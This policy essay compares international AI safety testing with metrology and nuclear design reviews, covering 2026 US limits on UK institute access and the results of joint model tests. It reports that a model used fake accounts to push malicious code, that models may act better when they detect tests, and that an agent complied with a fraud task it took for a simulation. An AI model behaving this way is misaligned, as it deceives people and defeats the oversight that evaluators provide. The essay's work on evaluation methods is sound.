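
Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an order that let agencies vet advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if developers volunteered, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). So in June 2026, the US government was using stronger legal tools to stop foreigners from accessing a model than to examine one itself.

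On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which the UK AI Security Institute had not tested. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, cites a Financial Times report that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. METR, an American nonprofit, had tested the model before release. The British institute did test OpenAI's new Astra model at about the same time.

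An explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and says a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave a blunter reason, "because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the British tests of Fable and Astra, unless US agencies had already finished testing those models.

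The request may also have affected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which came out on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but neither company had confirmed it when the article appeared.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had withdrawn the request. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The Telegraph also said Britain had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied behind the scenes (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026).

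There is little public evidence of what the British institute has seen since then. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), by late October it had compared Mythos 5 with newer Claude models in a study of how they behave during hacking tests. It could have done that after the newer models were released. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and it is unclear whether the institute tested that model beforehand. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing a week later, treat access as restored but no longer something the institute can take for granted.

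Going by the dates of the two newspaper reports, the interruption lasted 17 days. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days by the second report. Either period is long for this kind of work. METR had access to the model for ten business days in total, so an institute shut out for 17 days can miss an entire pre-release test.

### How much the reversal should reassure other institutes

The June directive strongly supports the pessimistic view that one government can end foreign access at will, since a single letter cut off every foreigner within hours. The evidence from September is more mixed. Butcher calls that month's instruction an order, but most accounts, including the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), call it a request. Anthropic appears to have complied, and may have had its own reasons for limiting Mythos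 5.1 to American organisations. But if a request was enough, access is even more fragile than the June directive suggests, because an official can make a request without a legal basis or a published reason.

On an optimistic reading, Washington backed down quickly because it also gains from British testing. It does gain from that work. The institute helped test Fable's safeguards, and American evaluators use Inspect, its free testing software. In another of its evaluations, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into accepting malicious code, and any government using the model would want to know that. Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. The reason may be better training, or the models may have detected that they were being tested. Hearing both views helps an American agency decide whether to trust those models.

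However, the reversal is weak evidence for this. No American official has said on the record that British tests were too useful to lose. The Telegraph attributes the reversal to lobbying, and a government may do an ally a favour without expecting anything in return. The White House was also becoming more open to safety measures in general. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents.

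The pessimistic view is therefore stronger for now, especially since the decision to restore access was also Washington's alone. A written agreement that let British and American testers start on the same day would be a much stronger sign that the United States valued the help. The outlook is worse for other members. Britain has what Bloomberg calls the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and a minister who took up its case in Washington. If Kenya or Canada lost access, it would have less to offer in return.

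### Why models invite more secrecy than airliners

An airliner's design files are valuable mainly to rival manufacturers. A foreign regulator who reads them learns how the aircraft works but gains no new power over the country that built it. Testing an AI model, however, means using it. A tester who can ask an unrestricted model to find flaws in software is also able to find flaws in American software, even without intending to do so.

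Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. A country that gets such a model a few weeks early can find and fix vulnerabilities in its own networks, or exploit them in other countries' networks. This advantage is greatest while nobody else has the model, which makes the White House's stated reason credible and explains why the dispute was about who tests first.

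The Chicago Convention avoids the problem by covering only civil aircraft, so a foreign civil regulator cannot use it to ask for a fighter jet's files. Reactors are a harder case, but governments can still separate a power plant's safety case from uranium enrichment technology, which can also produce material for bombs. Frontier models often allow no such separation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1, which is on general sale, and Mythos 5.1, which is reserved for vetted users, are the same model with different safeguards.

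A home state could let foreign institutes test only the version of a model with full safeguards. The institutes could then check whether the safeguards hold. But to learn how much damage the model could do if someone got past the safeguards, they need to test it without them, and security officials have the most reason to refuse that kind of access.

Theft is a further worry. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly the British institute's chief scientist, told the Guardian that leading AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, officials may reasonably hesitate to widen access. The worry is strongest when an institute holds a copy of the model. A tester who works through an API never receives a copy, and the developer can log every request and cut the connection.

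Institutes could reduce the risk further by sending security-cleared staff to work on the developer's premises. They could also send their test questions to the American institute and receive only the scores. Foreign staff would then have no access to the model, but the other members would have to trust the American institute to run the tests properly and report the results in full.

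## Running the same tests in several countries and comparing the results

An institute can check a foreign partner's scores by running the same test on the same model and comparing results. National measurement laboratories, which maintain their countries' standards for quantities such as mass, length and voltage, check one another this way under a 1999 arrangement.

### How measurement laboratories check one another

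A regulator in Germany may need to know whether it can accept a calibration certificate from Brazil. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) drew up an arrangement, the CIPM MRA, to settle such questions. The directors of national laboratories signed the arrangement, *Mutual Recognition of National Measurement Standards and of Calibration and Measurement Certificates* (1999), themselves, so it is not a treaty, although the committee acted under one, the Metre Convention. The arrangement began with 38 countries and two international organisations. By January 2021 it covered 258 institutes, according to *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021) from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). The laboratories had registered almost 1,400 comparisons by 2016, according to the Working Group on the CIPM MRA Review's *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016).

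In a typical comparison, one laboratory prepares a stable item, such as a metal weight or an electrical resistor, and sends it round the others. Each participant measures it without seeing the other results. It reports a value and an uncertainty, meaning how far the true value could plausibly lie from the reported one, usually with 95% confidence. The organisers then work out a reference value, often a weighted average of the results. A common way to score each laboratory is:

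E = (own result − reference) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

U₁ is the laboratory's stated uncertainty and U₂ is the uncertainty of the reference. The laboratory agrees with the reference if E is between −1 and 1. Outside that range, the laboratory has either made an error or claimed more precision than it has. A laboratory that cannot explain the gap must state a larger uncertainty in the arrangement's public database or withdraw its claim to offer that measurement.

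The same arithmetic works for AI. Suppose a British and a Korean institute give one model the same hacking exercises, and the British institute reports a success rate of 67.5% and the Korean one 62.0%. There is no reference value, so each result serves as the other's reference. Whether the results agree depends on the uncertainty each institute states as well as on the two percentages. If each states ±6 points, E is 5.5 / √(6² + 6²), or about 0.65, and the results agree. If each states ±3 points, E is about 1.3, and someone has to look for the cause.

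The formula assumes that the two sets of errors are independent. When institutes use the same questions, their errors are not independent, because an unusually easy set raises both scores. Their uncertainties should then include only what can differ between them, such as the prompts, the marking and the randomness in the model's answers.

### The pilot of 2024

The first joint test by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes came closest to a laboratory comparison. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the aim was to learn how to test together, so it did not matter that the tests were too easy for leading models. All three institutes ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0,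 a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The SQuAD2.0 score (F1) reflects both how much of the model's answer is right and how much of the right answer it covers.

| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| Britain | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
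| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their first scores still differed by more than five points. They shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the difference to how their software picked out the final answer and how long it let the model reason. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. This is a small example of what a network should do. Singapore learned of a problem it might not have found alone, trusted its partners' diagnosis and corrected its result.

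The institutes did not calculate E scores, but these can be worked out from their figures. With the ± figures taken at face value, the corrected American and British results for GSM8K still disagree, with an E of about 2. The institutes did not define those ± figures, but they match one standard error for GSM8K's 1,319 questions. Doubling them to reach 95% confidence lowers E to about 1.0, the boundary between agreement and disagreement. The real disagreement is probably larger than that because the two institutes used the same questions.

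On SQuAD2.0, the American score was 9.4 points above the British one, and E is above 9 even with doubled uncertainties. The institutes had deliberately written different prompts to see the effect, so neither had made a mistake. But the stated uncertainties, such as the American ±0.3, leave out the choice of prompt, which moved the score far more than chance did. A measurement laboratory would count its choice of method as a source of uncertainty if another reasonable method gave a different answer. The members concluded that reporting a range of scores across several prompting strategies describes a model more fully.

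The American institute alone ran a third test, in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap. The members decided they needed native speakers.

### The multilingual test

Singapore and Japan led the main part of the second exercise, and the Network presented the results in Paris in February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account. Singapore tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Members translated the prompts, another AI model marked the answers, and native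 speakers at the institutes checked the marks.

On average, one model gave an acceptable answer 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaking. The Japanese team found that jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Privacy was an exception. One model's rate of acceptable answers to privacy prompts was about 8 points lower in English than in its best other language, and the other model's was about 14 points lower.

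The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%. Often the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

Human reviewers were not a reliable reference either. Four Korean reviewers disagreed on several answers, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Canadian staff, who reviewed the Cantonese answers, pointed out that T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A prompt asking for its text, meant as a request to break the law, was therefore harmless there, so the correct judgment depended on the country, unlike the mass of a piece of metal weighed in different laboratories.

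Australia and Japan also ran the tests themselves, in Mandarin and Japanese, with the same settings as Singapore but slightly different computing arrangements. Their results could have been used to compare the laboratories, but the main findings do not show their scores alongside Singapore's, so readers cannot calculate an E score for any of the three.

Britain led a second part, on hacking. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes tests of Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and on a larger French set. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The members agreed on prompts in advance and used the same software, Inspect, which spared them much of the investigation that the pilot had required. They also warned readers not to treat the results of either part as evidence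 that a model was safe or unsafe to release.

### The agentic test

The third exercise moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. The members published it when they met in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Every member except the United States took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands: Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on hacking.

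In Singapore's strand, two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools to do things such as read files or send messages. Some tasks were openly harmful, and an agent passed by refusing. Others were ordinary jobs in which a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction that the agent had to ignore. The rest were vague or risky requests, such as posting a list of messages when one of them contained a password. An agent could pass these by finishing the job safely or asking for clarification.

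Human reviewers passed the larger, closed model on 33–57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller, open model on 14–35%. These low rates do not measure safety alone, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because of execution problems.

The Canadian team saw the opposite effect in Farsi. Agents often began a harmful task but completed only part of it because they could not use the translated tools. The team therefore expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A careful agent and an incompetent one could get the same pass rate, so joint tests need to score harm and ability separately.

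Two AI models also judged the agents' work. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human reviewers in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives averages of about 23% and 28%. On 156 tasks, 23% is about 36 disagreements. If all of them were in the same direction, an institute that relied on the AI judge would report a pass rate 23 percentage points higher or lower than the human reviewers'.

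When they disagreed, the judges were usually more lenient than the human reviewers, for instance when an agent began a harmful job and then paused to ask a question. But in Mandarin both judges were stricter than the reviewers, so the same correction cannot work for every language. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

### Which settings changed the hacking scores

For the hacking strand, the British institute, the EU AI Office and the Australian institute ran two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Then they changed one setting at a time.

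| Setting | Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (randomness of the model's output) | From 0.55 up to 1.15 | Higher values hurt one of the two models |
| Token limit | From 2.5 to 5 million | Almost none |
| Prompt | Extra reasoning instructions or an example | No significant effect |
| Tools | One of the usual tools removed | No significant effect, but agents used far more tokens |
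| Attempts per task | Up to 10 | Uncertainty fell over the first five, then levelled off |

Temperature was the only setting that clearly affected success. As it rose, one of the two models tried more distinct approaches but solved fewer tasks. Seah and colleagues suggest that other limits on randomness protected the other model from this decline. Their analysis and summary differ on which model declined. The choice of test affected success much more than temperature did. With the standard prompt, the better model solved 67.5% of Intercode but only about 10% of Cybench.

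The same model's score on Intercode fell from 67.5% to 62.0% when extra reasoning instructions were added to the prompt. The hypothetical British and Korean example uses these two scores. The institutes' statistical analysis of both models and both tests found no significant effect of prompting, which fits the version of the example where the uncertainties are wide and the two results agree.

Members also found faults in the tests by reading transcripts. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and the mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the computer environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Many of these tasks could still be solved another way, but the published scores may understate what the models could do. An institute that fixed such faults without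 telling the others would get higher scores than one that did not, even with identical settings.

### What the joint tests have not covered

The Network does not seem to have published a fourth exercise. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found none by October 2026, fifteen months after the third. AISI's account of the Network's July 2026 meeting mentions no new joint test either.

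In 2024, the American and British institutes jointly assessed OpenAI's o1 before its release. None of the three exercises set out to assess a new frontier model in this way. The first two used models already available to the public. In the third, the members hid the models' names and said methods mattered more than results. A government could not have used any of the three exercises to decide whether to worry about a new product.

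The exercises did not score the institutes against a reference. Only the pilot published separate scores for each institute that readers can easily compare. In the hacking strand of the third exercise, three institutes ran the same baseline, but the main results are broken down by model and setting rather than by institute. A Canadian official deciding how far to trust an Australian voltage measurement could look up the Australian measurement laboratory's record, but would find no similar record for AI tests.

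### Who designed the tests and who ran them

A few members did most of the work of running the models. Adan and colleagues used the published reports of the three exercises to record which institutes led, which designed part of a test and which ran models. They separate designing a test from running it because an institute that writes good questions may still need someone else's computers and model access to repeat the test.

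| Institute | Exercises led | Exercises with a design role | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Britain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya's role grew between the second exercise and the third. In the multilingual test, its staff reviewed and analysed answers in Kiswahili. For the agentic test, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, with tools, and helped to analyse the hacking results. But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and led the scoring. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the agentic test's design without leading the test, Kenya's is the only one with no record of running a model.

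Money alone does not seem to explain why some countries have no record of running a model. Canada is a rich country and has no such record, and its staff translated, reviewed and analysed, much as Kenya's did. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran models in the third exercise but designed no new part of the test.

The evidence has limits, most of which Adan and colleagues acknowledge. Lead institutes may have described their own work more fully than that of others, so a zero in the table means only that the reports mention no such role. The pilot's report names only its three leads. The documents also don't establish whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models but could not, or agreed to specialise in languages. The coding is also incomplete. It lists only the Cantonese and Farsi analyses for Canada in the multilingual exercise, but Vij and colleagues credit Canada with the Telugu analysis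 as well. The broad pattern still holds, because the reports state explicitly that Singapore and Britain ran most of the tests.

Adan and colleagues are mainly concerned about independence. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Spreading the work also helps catch errors. In the pilot, the fault in Singapore's first GSM8K score came to light because two other institutes had run the same test. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran all ten languages, and only two of them were also run elsewhere. A similar fault could have lowered the scores in the other eight without anyone noticing.

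Running the tests centrally does keep the settings identical and save small institutes from duplicating work. It also frees native speakers of Kiswahili or Farsi to review answers, which may be more useful than having them maintain software. The Network could keep most of these benefits by having one institute run the full test while every other member repeats a small part of it, perhaps 50 questions, and publishes its score.

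### Why AI lacks a stable reference item

Measurement laboratories can compare results because the item they send round hardly changes, and they check it before and after the journey. A model hosted on a developer's own computers is less stable. The developer can withdraw it or update it, so two institutes that test it a month apart may be testing different versions. Two providers may also serve versions of different numerical precision under the same name.

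Open models solve this part of the problem because their files can be copied exactly, and a checksum (a short code computed from a file) can confirm that two institutes hold the same copy. This makes an open model a more stable reference item than a metal weight, which can gather dirt or lose material. The Network could choose one open model and one secret set of questions, ask every institute to state a result and an uncertainty, and calculate the E scores. However, the model would soon become outdated. An institute might measure a two-year-old model perfectly and still not know how to get the best performance out of a new one.

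Unlike the mass of a weight, a fixed model's success rate exists only for a particular combination of questions, prompt, tools, token limit and marking, so the reference would have to include the whole setup. If the organisers prescribed every detail, they would mostly learn whether institutes can follow instructions. They would learn more by prescribing only the question that the test should answer and letting each institute choose its own method. The spread of results would then show how much the choice of method affects the score.

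Unlike a metal weight, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Seah and colleagues found signs of such detection in the agentic test. One task was to invent an identity and apply for a US Social Security number. An agent complied, but called the task an exercise and advised the user to run such simulations responsibly. In English, the reviewers counted at least two cases in which the larger model seemed aware of the simulation and five for the smaller one. That is a small share of 156 tasks, but it includes only cases in which an agent revealed this awareness in writing.

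More capable models make the problem harder. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the British institute's hacking tests, and one possible reason is that they detected they were being tested. If so, they might not behave as well in real use. In the Social Security case, the agent may have gone along with a harmful request because it thought nothing was real. A model that detects a test can therefore look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

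This can distort comparisons between institutes. Suppose a model behaves safely 95% of the time when it detects a test and 70% of the time when it does not. One institute builds a realistic environment, where the model detects the test in 20% of runs, and measures a safety rate of 75%. Another uses a crude environment, where the model detects the test in 80% of runs, and measures 90%. The results differ by 15 points even though both institutes ran their tests correctly. If both had used the crude environment, they would have agreed on 90%, with an E close to zero, and both would have overestimated the model's safety rate in real use by 20 points.

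Agreement between institutes is therefore weaker evidence when they test an AI model than when they measure a weight, because the same flaw can mislead all of them. In a joint test, institutes could check for this flaw directly by varying how realistic the environment is, as the members varied temperature, and reporting how much the score changes. If several institutes built their environments separately, they would also be less likely to give the model the same clues.

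## Reviewing one reactor design together

The Network's joint tests compared methods and did not assess whether a particular model was safe. Nuclear regulators have worked together on the harder question of whether a particular design is safe, because several of them often have to review the same one at once. Utilities in Finland, France, China and Britain all chose the EPR, a large reactor made by the French company Areva, and each country's regulator had to license it under its own law. A regulator that starts from nothing repeats work already done abroad, but one that adopts a foreign approval may miss a fault and will still have to answer for it at home. Aviation authorities deal with this problem through validation, a shorter second check, while nuclear regulators examine a design together and then decide separately.

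### The Multinational Design Evaluation Programme

In 2005 the American, French and Finnish nuclear regulators were cooperating on the EPR, a reactor design. A year later their arrangement became the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP). Its secretariat was the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. According to MDEP's *Phase 1 Summary Report*, which covers 2006 to 2021, the programme grew from ten regulators to sixteen by 2017, including those of China, Russia and India.

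Each reactor design had a working group of interested regulators, and by 2018 there were six. Specialists met in subgroups on subjects such as severe accidents or digital controls. Members sent one another advance copies of their findings and the questions they had put to vendors. They kept documents in a library that only participating regulators could open. When a group agreed on a technical point, it published a common position. MDEP published 39 of these in fifteen years, along with 43 technical reports, which helped members see where national practices differed and why.

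The regulators also shared inspections of the factories that make reactor parts. One regulator would inspect a supplier under its own rules, and regulators from other countries would take part and use any findings that were relevant under theirs. This let the visiting regulators learn about the supplier with little effort.

Each national regulator still made its own licensing decisions. A common position could help a regulator in an argument with a vendor, but it was not binding.

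The biggest obstacle was that members put their national work first, but confidentiality was also a problem. In MDEP's *EPR Working Group Closure Report* (2021), the regulators admit that they only partly achieved their aim of sharing detailed design information, because every country classed some of it as commercially sensitive. They partly solved this by inviting vendors to meetings and asking for their consent. The group also gave regulators information that they could not get at home, since a plant's owner could not tell its own regulator about EPR projects elsewhere.

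Members tended to leave when they no longer had a project. Canada left the EPR group in 2012 after finishing its review, the United States in 2016 after suspending its own, and Sweden in 2019 after its project ended. AI institutes have less reason to leave, because people in every member country use the leading models.

MDEP is smaller now. It closed three of its design groups at the end of 2021, and the EPR members moved their discussions to a standing NEA committee. Eight regulators planned to keep working on a Russian and a Chinese design, without the United States or France. NEA's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP)* now lists six participating countries and two design groups.

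### The flaw in the EPR's control systems

A reactor has control systems, which run it in normal conditions, and safety systems, which take over when something goes wrong. The two should be independent, so that a fault that disables the controls doesn't disable the safety systems too. On 2 November 2009, Britain's HSE (whose nuclear arm later became the Office for Nuclear Regulation, or ONR), France's ASN and Finland's STUK announced that the original design of the EPR broke this principle. Their *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009) attributed the problem to "complex interconnectivity" between the two kinds of system.

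The EPR relied on two computer platforms. Teleperm XS, designed for nuclear plants, protected the reactor in an accident. SPPA-T2000, an ordinary industrial product, ran the plant in normal conditions but also performed some of the protection functions (ASN, 2012). A further problem, according to ONR (2024), was that the same company had originally developed both technologies, so both might contain the same software bug.

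A bug shared by both platforms can make them much more likely to fail together. Suppose, as an invented example, that each platform fails to act once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail together is the product of the two, or one in 100 million. If one failure in a hundred instead comes from a shared bug, both fail together about once in a million times, a hundred times as often. The British regulator objected to reasoning of this kind from the companies, which had claimed such high reliability for the two platforms that they could treat a joint failure as practically impossible.

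The British had three other concerns, according to World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator*. The most important safety systems had too many links to less important ones. The control room lacked simple, hardwired equipment to back up its computer screens. Many control systems met a lower engineering standard than their role required.

| Country | First raised | Main change | Regulator's acceptance |
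|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | December 2008 | Hardwired backup system | Overall design in 2014, with further studies required |
| Britain | April 2009 | Hardwired backup system, one-way links and lower reliability claims | November 2010, with some actions outstanding |
| France | October 2009 | Some protection functions duplicated on Teleperm XS | April 2012 |

In Britain, the companies agreed that data would flow only from the most important safety systems to less important ones. They upgraded the control systems, reduced their reliability claims and added a hardwired safety system. The hardwired system runs no software, so it cannot share a bug with the computer-based systems it backs up.

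Finland's plant also got a hardwired backup, but its regulator, STUK, took longer to satisfy. In June 2010 STUK saw no need for notable changes to the revised plans, but it asked the plant's owner to define more clearly how systems that back each other up would stay independent (World Nuclear News, *Stuk requests more details on EPR systems*). STUK was still asking for evidence of independence when it approved the overall design four years later (World Nuclear News, *Regulator approves Olkiluoto I&C architecture*).

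In France, the utility EDF kept both platforms and copied some protection functions from the industrial one, SPPA-T2000, onto the nuclear one, Teleperm XS. Teleperm XS could then take over if SPPA-T2000 failed during certain accidents.

ONR attributes the French choice to timing, since the French plant's design was further along when the regulators made their statement. That is probably only part of the explanation, because Finland had started building its EPR in 2005 and still got a hardwired backup. MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020) also lists different national rules on backup systems, customers' preferences and designers' choices.

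There was also a technical argument for restraint. ASN's expert committee on reactors noted in *Avis et recommandation du GPR du 16/06/2011* (2011) that an extra backup helps the plant tolerate some failures but makes the arrangement more complex. The MDEP members later took a similar view, supporting backups only where these did not make the design too complicated. They had learned from experience that shared faults in safety systems come mainly from mistakes in maintenance and calibration, and every added system requires more of that work.

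The British review is the clearest evidence that cooperation affected a decision. British law lets a company refuse a safety improvement if the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. ONR took the hardwired backup in the Finnish design as a sign that adding one to the British design would not take disproportionate effort. The companies added it, which made the plant safer.

### The BWRX-300

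The BWRX-300 is a small reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi, partly based on a large American design with about five times its output. Ontario Power Generation is building the first one in Canada, and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) plans another at Clinch River in Tennessee. CNSC and NRC's *Charter* (2022) set a more ambitious goal than MDEP's. The Canadian and American regulators hoped eventually to carry out joint safety reviews or accept each other's technical conclusions. The charter left both countries' requirements and licensing decisions unchanged.

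The two regulators shared expertise as well as documents. Canada's reactors use heavy water and natural uranium, so the Canadian staff had little experience with a boiling-water design. *In an international industry, regulators cross the border too* (Wald, 2025) reports that the US regulator gave them the same training as its own staff, along with the computer codes it uses to analyse the fuel. Britain joined the wider arrangement on new reactors in 2024, and Poland, which has no nuclear plants yet, became an observer.

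The companies propose topics for joint work. One was a plan to build the reactor's containment from steel modules filled with concrete. Canadian design standards did not cover containments built this way, so the Canadian regulator relied on a rule that permits a new approach if it is at least as safe. The vendor submitted its method to the American regulator in May 2023 and revised it twice after a joint audit and further questions from the American staff. The American staff issued their evaluation in August 2024, and Canada granted a construction licence in spring 2025.

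The NRC and CNSC issued their joint findings in December 2025 in the *Joint Report on GEH BWRX-300 Steel-Plate Composite Containment Vessel* (2025), which does not bind either regulator. Staff of both regulators found the method an acceptable way to meet their requirements. NRC staff attached limitations and conditions to their approval, while CNSC staff recorded comments for the vendor to address.

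It is hard to tell how much time this saved. In September 2026 the American regulator issued a construction permit for Clinch River after a 14-month review, four months ahead of schedule (World Nuclear News, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*, 2026). Canada's review had taken about two and a half years. Cooperation may have helped, but the American regulator was also under presidential orders to speed up reviews, TVA already held a permit covering the site's suitability, and the two countries' procedures differ. Senior regulators from Canada, the United States and Britain said that sharing technical information had made assessments faster, but that trust takes time to build (World Nuclear News, *Canada-US-UK regulatory cooperation*).

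The collaboration has continued despite a trade war. Wald noted in March 2025 that the trade war had increased support in Canada for a domestic reactor instead of the American one. Nine months later the regulators published their report on the steel modules, and in 2026 CNSC, the Canadian regulator, said the collaboration was continuing and new topics were under consideration. Both countries had a reason to keep cooperating because each had a reactor to license.

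### The IAEA's harmonization initiative

Most countries that want a small reactor lack a partner as close as Canada and the United States are to each other. In 2022 the IAEA started the Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative for regulators and industry worldwide. By 2024 regulators had worked out a six-step process for using another regulator's completed assessment. They then developed guides, templates and questionnaires to help staff apply it, according to the IAEA's *Regulatory Cooperation Toolkit*. The IAEA had published the toolkit by August 2026 (ONR, 2026).

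The second phase of the initiative was due to end in late 2026, according to Rostechnadzor (2025), the Russian regulator and a participant. An IAEA director has described the long-term aspiration as a global framework for reviewing advanced reactors. So far, the initiative has produced procedures for cooperation, but no licence that several countries accept. It has also begun to support a joint early review of the lead-cooled EAGLES-300 reactor, according to Modern Power Systems' *First international pre-licensing project for Pb-cooled SMRs*.

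### Why there is still no common licence

Two decades after MDEP began, a company with a reactor licence in one member country still needs a separate licence in another. Regulators in MDEP's subgroup on the EPR's controls found that even this reactor's control systems differed between Finland, France, Britain and China, although they had started with the impression that they were reviewing a standard design.

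Such differences cost money, but the amount is disputed. In January 2024 the company building EPRs at Hinkley Point in England said it had made 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations, using 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. ONR could not trace most of the changes to its own requirements, and estimated that changes agreed during its design review had added less than 5% to the steel and concrete. ONR was judging its own conduct, so its estimate calls for some caution, but the companies never used their right to argue that a change was grossly disproportionate. The new control systems did need more space and cooling, and together with ventilation changes they led to an extra floor on two buildings. ONR accepts that the agreed changes took more effort than the companies had expected.

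Defenders of separate decisions can point to the flaw in the EPR. Areva was French, so a system that relied on approval by the home state would have left ASN to find the flaw. STUK raised it ten months before ASN did, and the HSE six months before. ASN might well have reached the same view without them, but there would have been fewer chances to find the flaw.

That argument supports having several reviewers more than it supports having several separate decisions. A single international panel that included Finnish specialists might have found the flaw just as early. It is also unclear how independent the three findings were, because specialists from MDEP's member regulators had been meeting to discuss the EPR's controls since January 2008. STUK's questions may have prompted the other two regulators to look.

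Accountability is a better reason to keep decisions separate. If a country's reactor fails, its parliament and courts will want to know why the regulator allowed it to run, and a regulator with one vote on a foreign panel could blame the panel. Jeremy Bowen, an official at the American regulator, told Wald that sovereignty and different regulatory structures ruled out a joint licensing decision, and probably always would. MDEP's members came to see identical requirements as the wrong goal and aimed to reduce differences one subject at a time.

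The critics have a stronger case about the remedies. The three regulators said in 2009 that different solutions would be equally safe. If so, a single solution would have given plant owners the same protection with less design work. But ONR has since found another advantage in the hardwired backup, which a cyber-attack on the plant's software cannot disable. It now considers this enough to justify the system by itself. A common remedy chosen in 2009 might not have included the backup.

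### Joint reviews of AI models

AI institutes could copy this arrangement without new legal powers. Several institutes would examine the same new model, divide the work by expertise and publish what they agreed on. Britain might lead on hacking and Singapore on behaviour in different languages, as they did in the joint tests. Each government would then decide how to respond, for instance by telling its ministries not to use the model for certain tasks.

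MDEP's common positions are a useful format for joint AI reports. The one on the EPR's controls lists five regulators that supported it and one, India's, that had no objection. It also has a space for any that disagreed. A joint AI report in this form would show a Japanese minister whether Japan's institute supported a finding. It would also let an institute dissent without blocking publication.

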